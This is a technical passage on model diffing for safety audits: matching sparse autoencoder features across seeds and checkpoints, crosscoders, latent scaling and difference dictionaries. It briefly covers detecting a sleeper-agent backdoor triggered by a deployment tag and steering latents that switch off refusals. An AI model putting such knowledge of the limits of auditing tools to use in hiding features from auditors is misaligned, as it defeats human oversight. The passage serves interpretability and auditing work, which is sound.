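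Researchers have begun to apply such corrections to sparse autoencoders. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested 512 latents of a small model for a link with sentiment and selected 129, aiming for at most 10 per cent false discoveries. The experiment used a single model, so it did not need a null distribution of drift.

When testing for drift between models, the number of benign runs limits how small a p-value can be. With 19 runs the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, but a single latent out of 32,768 would need one below 0.000003 to pass Benjamini–Hochberg at $\alpha = 0.1$, which would take about 330,000 benign runs. One alternative is to pool the null scores of latents that fire about equally often, assuming their noise is similar. Another is to standardise each latent's drift by its usual variation, record the largest value in each benign run, and accept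 only latents in the suspect model that exceed all 19 maxima. The chance of any false alarm across the whole dictionary is then about 5 per cent, but smaller real changes will go undetected. An auditor with few runs will therefore learn more by testing a short list of safety-relevant directions, chosen before she looks at the suspect model, than by searching every latent.

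## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

A list of directions chosen in advance can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. To search for them, the auditor can train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the base model and another on its successor, then look for latents in the second dictionary that have no counterpart in the first. Each SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily, so she has to pair them up before she can find the unmatched ones.

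### Ways of pairing latents

The simplest method takes each latent in one dictionary and finds the latent in the other whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with it. Several latents may end up with the same partner. Mutual nearest neighbours, which Conneau and colleagues used to collect reliable word pairs, avoid this by keeping a pair only if each member is the other's closest match. All other latents stay unmatched. One-to-one assignment instead gives every latent exactly one partner. If $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions, of length one, in two dictionaries of $m$ latents each, the task is to find the permutation $\pi$ that maximises

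$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

The Hungarian algorithm solves this exactly without trying every permutation.

Two latents from each dictionary are enough to make the methods disagree. Suppose their cosines are as follows.

| | New latent A | New latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Old latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Old latent 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Matching each old latent to its highest-cosine counterpart pairs both 1 and 2 with A. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps only the pair of 1 and A. The Hungarian algorithm matches 1 with B and 2 with A, because their total cosine (0.80 + 0.80) is higher than that of matching 1 with A and 2 with B (0.90 + 0.10).

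Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) replaced the highest-cosine rule with the Hungarian algorithm and found that the two sets of matched latents shared about 98 per cent of their members. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) also found that the choice of method hardly affected the share of matched latents. The cut-off matters more. The Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a partner, so researchers usually count a pair as a match only if its cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of 46 degrees or less. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely reaches 0.1.

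Another option is to compare when latents fire. The auditor runs the same text through both models and records the strengths $h_j$ and $h'_k$ of two latents at every token. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the activation similarity as

$$\rho = \frac{E[h_j h'_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\;E[h_k'^2]}},$$

which is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional. This comparison needs no common coordinates, so it also works for models of different widths if their tokens line up. A decoder cosine is meaningful only if the two models' coordinates are comparable, as they should be within a lineage.

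Suvorikova and colleagues prove that activation similarity and decoder cosine can disagree completely, with one equal to 1 and the other equal to 0, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. The two measures disagree partially when a latent splits. Suppose the old dictionary has one latent for harmful requests and the new one has four with the same direction, each active on a different quarter of those requests. Each of the four has a decoder cosine of 1 with the old latent, but an activation similarity of only $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. One-to-one assignment would match one of the four to the old latent and give the other three unrelated partners, so those three would look like new features.

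In an audit, it also matters whether two matched latents have the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, separately removed the contribution of its Hungarian match in another dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in the output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

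This test is expensive because it runs the rest of the network for every latent. A cheaper one compares what two latents add at their own layer. Relative to the first latent's contribution, the squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the second latent's overall strength to the first's. Li predicts a pass if this is at most 0.25, and the prediction was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs on the first set of test images. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the expression is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. So a pair can meet the condition only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. At the customary cut-off of 0.7, a pair fails even if the two latents always fire together.

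Optimal transport replaces the yes-or-no match with a graded one, in which a latent can divide its mass among several partners. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a mass proportional to its mean squared strength. They then move the mass of one dictionary onto the other in the way that minimizes the total dissimilarity between matched latents, weighted by the mass moved. In dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories, one latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 99 per cent of its mass to a single partner, but that made up only 55 per cent of the partner's mass. A one-to-one method could have recorded this match without showing that the other 45 per cent came from other latents. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) applies transport to the activations on which each latent fires, because matching by decoder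 directions is less accurate between distant layers.

### The same model with two seeds

Whichever method the auditor chooses, she will find unmatched latents even if the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model, using the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They computed one Hungarian matching from the decoder directions and another from the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 per cent of latents were shared in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent in dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B.

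The proportion of shared latents fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. As SAEs from more seeds were added, the share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Very small dictionaries are far more consistent. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with only 15 latents on sentences from a model's reasoning. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3 per cent) matched between two runs. Fifteen latents may be enough to capture broad kinds of reasoning step, such as backtracking or checking a result, but hardly enough to capture something as specific as a plan to deceive an overseer.

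Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured the stability of individual latents by counting how often a latent from one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

| Dictionary | Condition for a match | Latents matched between two seeds |
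|---|---|---|
| 15 latents (Venhoff and colleagues) | Cosine above 0.7 | 93.3% |
| 16,384 latents, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| 32,768 latents, Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| 131,072 latents, Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |

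These rows differ in model and matching condition as well as size. The condition alone can change the result greatly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5 to 50 million tokens and matched them with versions trained on 500 million. Encoder and decoder matching gave the same partner for 67 to 85 per cent of latents, but only 2 to 47 per cent also had both cosines above 0.7.

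Agreement on the partner is weak evidence by itself that two latents represent the same feature. In one such pair, with a mean cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent fired on medical topics and the second on mathematical expressions and code. Even the strict figures may be too high for independent runs, because two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights. They also found that SAEs trained on 25 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, so an auditor can't infer from good reconstruction that the latents are reproducible.

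### Explanations and attempted remedies

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training loss, which has many local minima. The seed determines which one the SAE reaches. This explains why dictionaries can differ, but not which latents will be unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Their directions also lie in a smaller subspace of the activation space, which recurs across seeds even though the individual directions don't. The main dimensions of this subspace, computed from one seed, accounted for the unstable directions of other seeds almost as well as for those of the first.

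An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen. The researchers generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions within a plane can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so SAEs trained with different seeds learn different sets.

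The case is less clear for real models. The effective dimension of the unstable latents in GPT-2 is still about 60 per cent of the full space, and a random direction would have roughly 60 per cent of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable latents may arise in other ways.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model has a fixed set of true features and prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary recovers the most common ones first and rarer ones as it grows. In two text embedding models, about 70 per cent of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents.

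If they are right, a rare feature can be missing from a dictionary merely because too few of the training texts contained it. Suppose the auditor trained the base model's dictionary on ordinary web text and the successor's on chat logs with many harmful requests. A feature that the base model had all along could then appear only in the second dictionary. She should train both dictionaries on the same text, with enough harmful material to capture the features she cares about. Rare features may still be less reliable. In a comparison of seeds by Suvorikova and colleagues, weak or rarely active latents made up 10 per cent of the total mass but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch.

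Some SAE designs are more stable than others. In the GPT-2 experiments, only 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable with the standard sparsity penalty, compared with 10 per cent when the SAE kept only the 64 strongest latents. But the SAE with the standard penalty explained less of the variation in the activations, 83 per cent compared with 89. Training the other SAE for longer reduced its share of unstable latents to about 8 per cent at 10 billion tokens, where it levelled off.

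Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, blame part of the instability on the fact that a latent's encoder direction $w$ can differ freely from its decoder direction $d$. If a single latent is to reconstruct a point $x = \alpha d$ without any offsets, then $(w \cdot x)\,d = x$, and therefore $w \cdot d = 1$. They impose this condition on every latent by training a free vector $a$ and setting

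$$w = a + \frac{1 - a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d.$$

Dictionaries from different seeds then resembled each other more throughout training, and almost no latents went unused. Resemblance here is the average cosine similarity between nearest neighbours, so the improvement can't be compared with the match rates above.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead collected latents from several seeds, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary one. But the method discards latents that seldom reappear, which could include a rare dangerous feature.

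SAEs can also appear stable because they share a starting point. Brzozowski and Chung argue that this explains the good results reported for another design, the archetypal SAE. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that other researchers' success in matching latents between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

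### How much an unmatched latent proves

An auditor can use the match rates to estimate how strongly a missing match suggests that a feature is new. Suppose she trains one dictionary of 32,768 latents for each model, and the match rate for an unchanged model is 42 per cent. Even if the successor were identical to the base, about 19,000 of its latents would have no match. If a new feature never has a match, a missing match is only 1/0.58 ≈ 1.7 times as likely for a new feature as for an old one. Searching eight base dictionaries instead of one lowers the unmatched share to 35 per cent and raises the ratio to 1/0.35 ≈ 2.9.

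She can do much better by first retraining the successor's dictionary with several seeds and keeping only the latents that reappear almost every time, which rules out those that appeared by chance in one dictionary. If the model had not changed, a latent that reappears in 95 per cent of dictionaries would be missing from a base dictionary only 5 per cent of the time. Its absence is therefore 20 times as likely if the feature is new as it would be if the model had not changed, and absence from several base dictionaries is even stronger evidence. This method requires many training runs and narrows the search, since only about half of the GPT-2 latents were that stable.

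A feature that seems to be missing from the base dictionaries may also have changed direction. If it has turned by more than 46 degrees, its decoder cosine falls below the cut-off, but it should still fire on the same texts, which activation similarity would reveal. Alternatively, the base dictionary may represent the feature with several latents. Li tests whether up to eight latents from the other dictionary, added one at a time, together reproduce the original latent's contribution.

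A readable description doesn't show that a latent is stable. Paulo and Belrose found good descriptions for many unmatched latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high-scoring descriptions even from a GPT-2 with random weights, where hardly any latents were stable. Instability alone isn't a good reason to dismiss a latent, either. Removing unstable latents had little effect on GPT-2's average prediction error, but removing a feature that is active on one prompt in ten thousand would also have little effect on that average.

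### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

A warm start avoids the need for matching by initializing the second SAE with the trained weights of the first instead of random ones. Latent 812 in the new dictionary then starts as a copy of latent 812 in the old one, so the auditor can compare the two directly. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang et al., 2024) uses a chain of warm starts, called SAE-Track, to follow features through pretraining.

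They justify it by showing that one training step can change an activation only slightly. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ the largest possible size of the gradient, and $L$ the most that an activation can move per unit of change in the weights, then

$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert \le \eta L G.$$

Most of the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, however, so the bound between neighbouring checkpoints is a thousand times looser.

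The first SAE for Pythia-410M was trained on activations from the untrained model, using 300 million tokens. Each later SAE started from its predecessor and needed only 5 or 15 million tokens. The series covers the first 33 checkpoints and every fifth one after that, because features change more slowly later in training.

Xu and colleagues divide the formation of features into three phases. In the first phase, the latents with a clear meaning respond to single tokens, such as "century", and the rest fire on what looks like noise. In the emergent phase, latents for broader concepts begin to form, such as one for user authentication that fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". In the convergent phase, both kinds stabilize. Some latents change meaning during training. One that responded to "firm" covered both the "solid" and "company" senses of the word at the start, but only the "company"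 sense at the end.

To measure how concepts form during training, the researchers took the 25 tokens in context that most strongly activated a latent at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity between the model's activations on these tokens and subtracted the average for random tokens. For most concepts, this difference rose gradually. Selecting the tokens by their activations at the end of training accounts for some of the rise.

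The cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its final direction was typically low at first, rose quickly in the emergent phase and levelled off late in training. Many latents' directions kept changing after their meanings, judged from their top examples, had settled. Vulić and colleagues saw a similar lag in word embeddings. If language models behave this way in general, a probe fitted at an intermediate checkpoint could lose accuracy even though the feature still means the same thing.

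### How much of the continuity comes from the warm start

A warm start makes neighbouring dictionaries similar whether or not the model's own features have persisted. Xu and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they compared the last SAE in the chain with one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint. The two had similar reconstruction error and a similar number of active latents, but two SAEs can match on these measures of overall performance and still have different latents.

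They then ran the chain backwards, starting from the final SAE and retraining it on successively earlier checkpoints. The patterns of formation and directional change looked much the same. This counts against the concern that latents formed early use up the dictionary's capacity and distort later results. It doesn't show how much continuity the warm starts create, because the backward chain also uses them.

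The finding that concepts form gradually is better supported, because one version of that measurement uses the model's own activations and relies on the SAE only to select the tokens. Xu and colleagues describe the method as a tool for studying training. They note that features can merge or change meaning between checkpoints, and they don't claim that the method can strictly follow every latent from start to finish.

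The finding that directions keep turning has the opposite weakness, because every SAE in the chain trains on new text, which could turn its directions even if the model did not change. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, give an idea of how large this effect can be. To study what changes when a language model learns to process images, they initialized the multimodal model's SAE from the base language model's SAE. For eight layers of PaliGemma 2, they did this twice, changing only the seed and the order of the data.

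Between the two runs, latents with the same index had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93, and 84 per cent scored 0.9 or above. Each layer has 16,384 latents, so about 2,600 per layer fell below 0.9 even though the model had not changed. Only about 72 per layer matched a latent with a different index most closely. Batra and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the dictionary is reproducible, but both runs began from the same SAE, so the 84 per cent is not comparable with the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found for independent seeds.

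An auditor who compared two fine-tunes this way and flagged every cosine below 0.9 could expect about 2,600 false alarms per layer. Comparing a fine-tune with the base should give fewer, because only one dictionary has been retrained. A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.93 = 0.14. If the two runs' errors are independent and equally large, each contributes 0.07, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.965.

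Batra and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by selecting the quarter of latents whose directions turned most and keeping those that respond to images. But there will always be a top quarter, even if the model hasn't changed. Their evidence that the selected latents matter therefore comes from later tests, where they remove a latent's direction and measure the effect on the model's answers.

The auditor can measure the noise directly by continuing to train the base dictionary on the base model, with as much new text as the successor's dictionary receives. This provides a control for dictionary training, alongside the benign fine-tunes that control for changes in the model. A latent is suspicious if its direction rotates clearly further in the successor's dictionary than in the control. She could still miss a new feature if the successor's dictionary is retrained so briefly that every latent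 stays close to its old role. In that case the dictionary would probably reconstruct activations poorly on prompts where the feature is active, so she should also compare reconstruction errors prompt by prompt.

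## Training one dictionary for several models

Even with warm starts, each model has its own dictionary, whereas a crosscoder uses a single dictionary for both models, so there are no features to match afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a research note that they described as preliminary.

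### From paired activations to shared latents

The auditor runs the same text through the base model and the fine-tune and records both activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{ft}}$, at the same layer and token. The crosscoder has an encoder for each model. It adds the two encoders' outputs and sets negative values to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}h^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{ft}}h^{\text{ft}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

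This gives one list of strengths, from which separate decoders rebuild the two activations:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}.$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{ft}}-\hat h^{\text{ft}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert\big).$$

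Unlike an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder leaves the lengths of its decoder columns free, because they carry the comparison. If only the fine-tune has a certain feature, a base column for it would add error and penalty and bring no benefit, so training shrinks that column towards zero. The relative decoder norm,

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert},$$

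is therefore near 1 for a latent specific to the fine-tune, near 0 for one specific to the base, and near 0.5 for a shared one.

The penalty uses the sum of the two lengths, $x + y$, rather than the length of the combined vector, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. The derivative of the combined length with respect to $y$ is $y/\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, so the pressure on a short column weakens as the column shrinks. With the sum, the pressure stays constant until the column reaches zero. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in their experiments because the combined length suits cases where nobody needs to find model-specific features.

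A crosscoder doesn't require the two models to share coordinates. If the fine-tune's whole activation space were rotated by $Q$, replacing $W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{ft}}$ by $W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{ft}}Q^\top$ and each $d_j^{\text{ft}}$ by $Qd_j^{\text{ft}}$, and rotating the offset too, would leave every strength, error and column length unchanged. A feature counts as the same in both models if it fires on the same inputs. A feature that only changed direction during fine-tuning should therefore appear as a shared latent with two different directions, and within a lineage the cosine between them measures how much the direction changed.

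Temporal referencing and joint training of word embeddings also establish the correspondence during training, but they change the vectors being studied. A crosscoder works on finished models because it learns a joint dictionary without changing either model. Errors can then come from the dictionary instead of an alignment map, since a poor training objective can make the dictionary describe the models differently where they don't differ.

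In their main test, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents. Nearly all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was low or negative. The researchers suspect the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. Most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

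### False model-specific latents

This is partly because many such latents aren't specific to one model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the L1 penalty, the sum of strengths and lengths in the loss above. The penalty can cause the problem in two ways, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

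Shrinkage affects features that fine-tuning has strengthened. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, in the same direction and on the same texts. If the crosscoder writes $a$ units to the chat model and $b$ to the base, the loss whenever the feature is active is

$$(1-a)^2 + (0.3-b)^2 + \lambda(a+b),$$

which is smallest at $a = 1-\lambda/2$ and $b = \max(0,\ 0.3-\lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the chat column has a contribution of 0.7 and the base column has none. The relative norm is 1, as if the feature were new, when fine-tuning has only made it about three times as strong.

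In decoupling, two latents replace a single shared one. One has only a chat column, the other has only a base column, and both fire whenever the shared latent would have. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the penalty, because $z\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + z\lVert d^{\text{ft}}\rVert$ doesn't depend on whether the two terms belong to one latent or to two. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent over the pair.

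Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of this kind in a crosscoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with a cosine above 0.9 between the chat column of one latent and the base column of the other. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts. Here the models seem to represent a concept identically but use it on different texts, which an auditor would want to know even though the concept isn't new.

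### Latent scaling

To expose false latents, Minder and colleagues take a latent's contribution to the chat model and compute how much of it also fits the base model's activations. For latent $j$ and a set of target vectors $y_i$, the best multiple is

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - y_i\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i z_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{ft}}\!\cdot y_i}{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert^2\,\sum_i z_j(x_i)^2}.$$

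The ratio of $\beta$ in the base model to $\beta$ in the fine-tuned model, $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{ft}}$, is near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally strongly.

The choice of target $y_i$ determines which fault the ratio detects. For shrinkage, $y_i$ is the activation minus every other latent's contribution. In the example above, $\beta^{\text{ft}} = 1/0.7 = 1.43$ and $\beta^{\text{base}} = 0.3/0.7 = 0.43$, so the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ is 0.3, which is the true ratio that the penalty had hidden. For decoupling, $y_i$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction. The twin latent puts the feature into the base reconstruction, so the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ is high. An auditor needs both ratios, because a decoupled feature is absent from the base error and would pass the shrinkage test.

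Minder and colleagues counted a latent as chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ was below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ was below 0.5. The L1 crosscoder had produced 3,176 latents that looked chat-only, meaning that the base column was at most a fifth as long as the chat column, but most of them failed this test. The worst affected latents also scored lowest on interpretability, which fits the earlier difficulty interpreting such latents.

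Latent scaling can also miss a feature that the base model already has, because it measures the feature there only along the chat model's direction. If a decoupled feature had also turned by 80 degrees, its ratio would be about $\cos 80° = 0.17$, and the auditor would mistake it for a new feature. The auditor can catch some of these cases by checking whether any base-only latent fires on the same texts, whatever its direction.

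### The BatchTopK repair

Changing the sparsity rule removes most of the false latents. Over a batch of $n$ inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the $nk$ largest values of $z_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero, so $k$ latents are active per input on average. There is no penalty on length to push a contribution of 0.3 down to zero. Training also disfavors decoupling, because a pair of twins takes up two of the $nk$ places where a shared latent takes up one.

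On the same Gemma models, with 100 active latents per token, most chat-only latents from BatchTopK passed the scaling test, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

They also tested whether the selected latents matter for behaviour. They added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from the real chat model's predictions. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap between base and chat activations near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, relative norm did not identify the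 latents that mattered most, and the lower-ranked half closed more of the gap than the upper half.

Many of the chat-only latents are clearly relevant to safety. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on unethical stereotypes, and others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the formatting tokens that mark where a turn begins or ends, so an auditor who ran only plain text through the two models would probably miss them.

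She would also miss anything the dictionary doesn't capture. All the latents together closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of a response but only 59 per cent over full responses, where the chat model's reconstruction error alone closed slightly more of it. Minder and colleagues concede that the method can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now fires on different texts.

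BatchTopK also favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it displaces a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. When the researchers selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that in an L1 crosscoder for two Claude models, model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They reproduced the effect with artificial data. With 4,096 latents available for 450 true features, shared and model-specific latents fired equally often, but with 1,024 latents for 700 features, the model-specific ones fired more. They infer that because features compete for latents, a latent useful to only one model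 has to represent several features to be included in the dictionary. This is a problem for auditors because a rare and specific dangerous feature would be among the first to be left without its own latent.

### A dictionary of differences

Shared features can't compete for places if they are absent from the data. Within a lineage, the auditor can subtract one model's activation from the other's,

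$$\delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}},$$

and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Whatever both models represent identically cancels out. The subtraction requires comparable coordinates, so unlike a crosscoder this method doesn't extend to models of different architectures.

On the Gemma 2 2B pair, the difference SAE's full reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the KL gap, compared with about 60 per cent for the BatchTopK crosscoder. The difference SAE's reconstruction error closed only 30 per cent on its own, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder's error. Dictionary size doesn't explain the advantage, because a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 per cent.

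Its latents are harder to interpret as features, though. A feature that grows from 0.3 to 1 leaves a difference of 0.7 along its direction, and so does a new feature of strength 0.7. A feature that keeps a strength of 1 but turns by an angle $\theta$ leaves a vector of length $2\sin(\theta/2)$. For a 30-degree turn, this vector has length 0.52 and points 105 degrees away from the old direction, so it resembles neither the old feature nor the new one. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to go back to the base model's activations, and latent scaling is one way to do so. She should also check the SAE's offset, because if fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same amount, as narrow training sometimes nearly does, the offset absorbs the shift and no latent needs to fire.

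### Setting latents aside for one model

Another way to limit the competition is to decide in advance how many latents each kind of feature gets. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models and gave them 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty. These latents could then fire often and account for most of what the models share. The model-specific latents fired less often and became easier to interpret.

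One test of this method used a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat a hateful sentence whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. When this model was compared with a helpful-only assistant model, about 90 per cent of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour or its trigger. This result is impressive, though the behaviour was blatant and the researchers knew what to expect.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve latents for differences between the models. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into a shared group and one exclusive group for each model. An exclusive latent's column for the other model is fixed at zero, and the other model's reconstruction error does not affect it. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive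 concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or the Mishra-Sharma design, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which the researchers consider worth accepting in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many.

A fixed quota of 5% for exclusive latents reserves about 6,550 places in a dictionary of 131,072, and training can fill those places whether or not the models differ in that many ways. Even two identical models could end up with full exclusive groups, so a latent's membership in such a group is no evidence that its feature is unique to one model.

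### What the comparison across architectures found

Jiralerspong and Bricken used their design on models with no common ancestry, pairing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3-8B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Because the tokenisers differ, they widened the text window in each model until both windows covered the same text, then paired the activations.

One test of the alignment used a direction that makes Llama sycophantic. The shared latents whose Llama columns were most similar to this direction were selected, and the weighted average of their Qwen columns made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent closely matched the original direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the shared dictionary seems to map directions between the models even when it doesn't contain them.

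Qwen's exclusive group contained a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the unsteered model refused to answer. Turning the latent up made it produce propaganda, and turning the latent down made it answer more truthfully. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's group had a latent for American exceptionalism. Steering each of the two main latents on 30 prompts had a strong effect in the model it came from and almost none in the other.

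GPT-OSS-20B had a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe. Turning it down stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the protected text instead of reciting it. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political latents from earlier work but not this one, so the method can find differences that researchers weren't looking for.

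"Exclusive" here describes how a model represents a concept, not whether it has information about it. Llama can presumably describe the Party's positions but has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear map between the models, used it to translate each latent's direction from one model to the other, and had another language model judge whether steering had a similar effect in both. All the ideological latents received the highest exclusivity score. But a poor map could produce the same result, and maps fitted on general text can be inaccurate for particular topics.

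Chance also affects which latents a training run finds. The Party latent appeared in every run, but the American exceptionalism latent and the narrower Chinese ones appeared only in some. Most exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tunes, the design had trouble isolating features, partly because it learned mirrored copies of the same feature, one for each model.

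### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is a hard case because it may change only a few activations slightly, which barely affects the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues therefore combine a crosscoder with the idea behind the difference SAE. Their Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80 per cent of its latents for differences, a set $N$, and adds a term to the loss that only these latents can reduce:

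$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{j\in N} z_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2.$$

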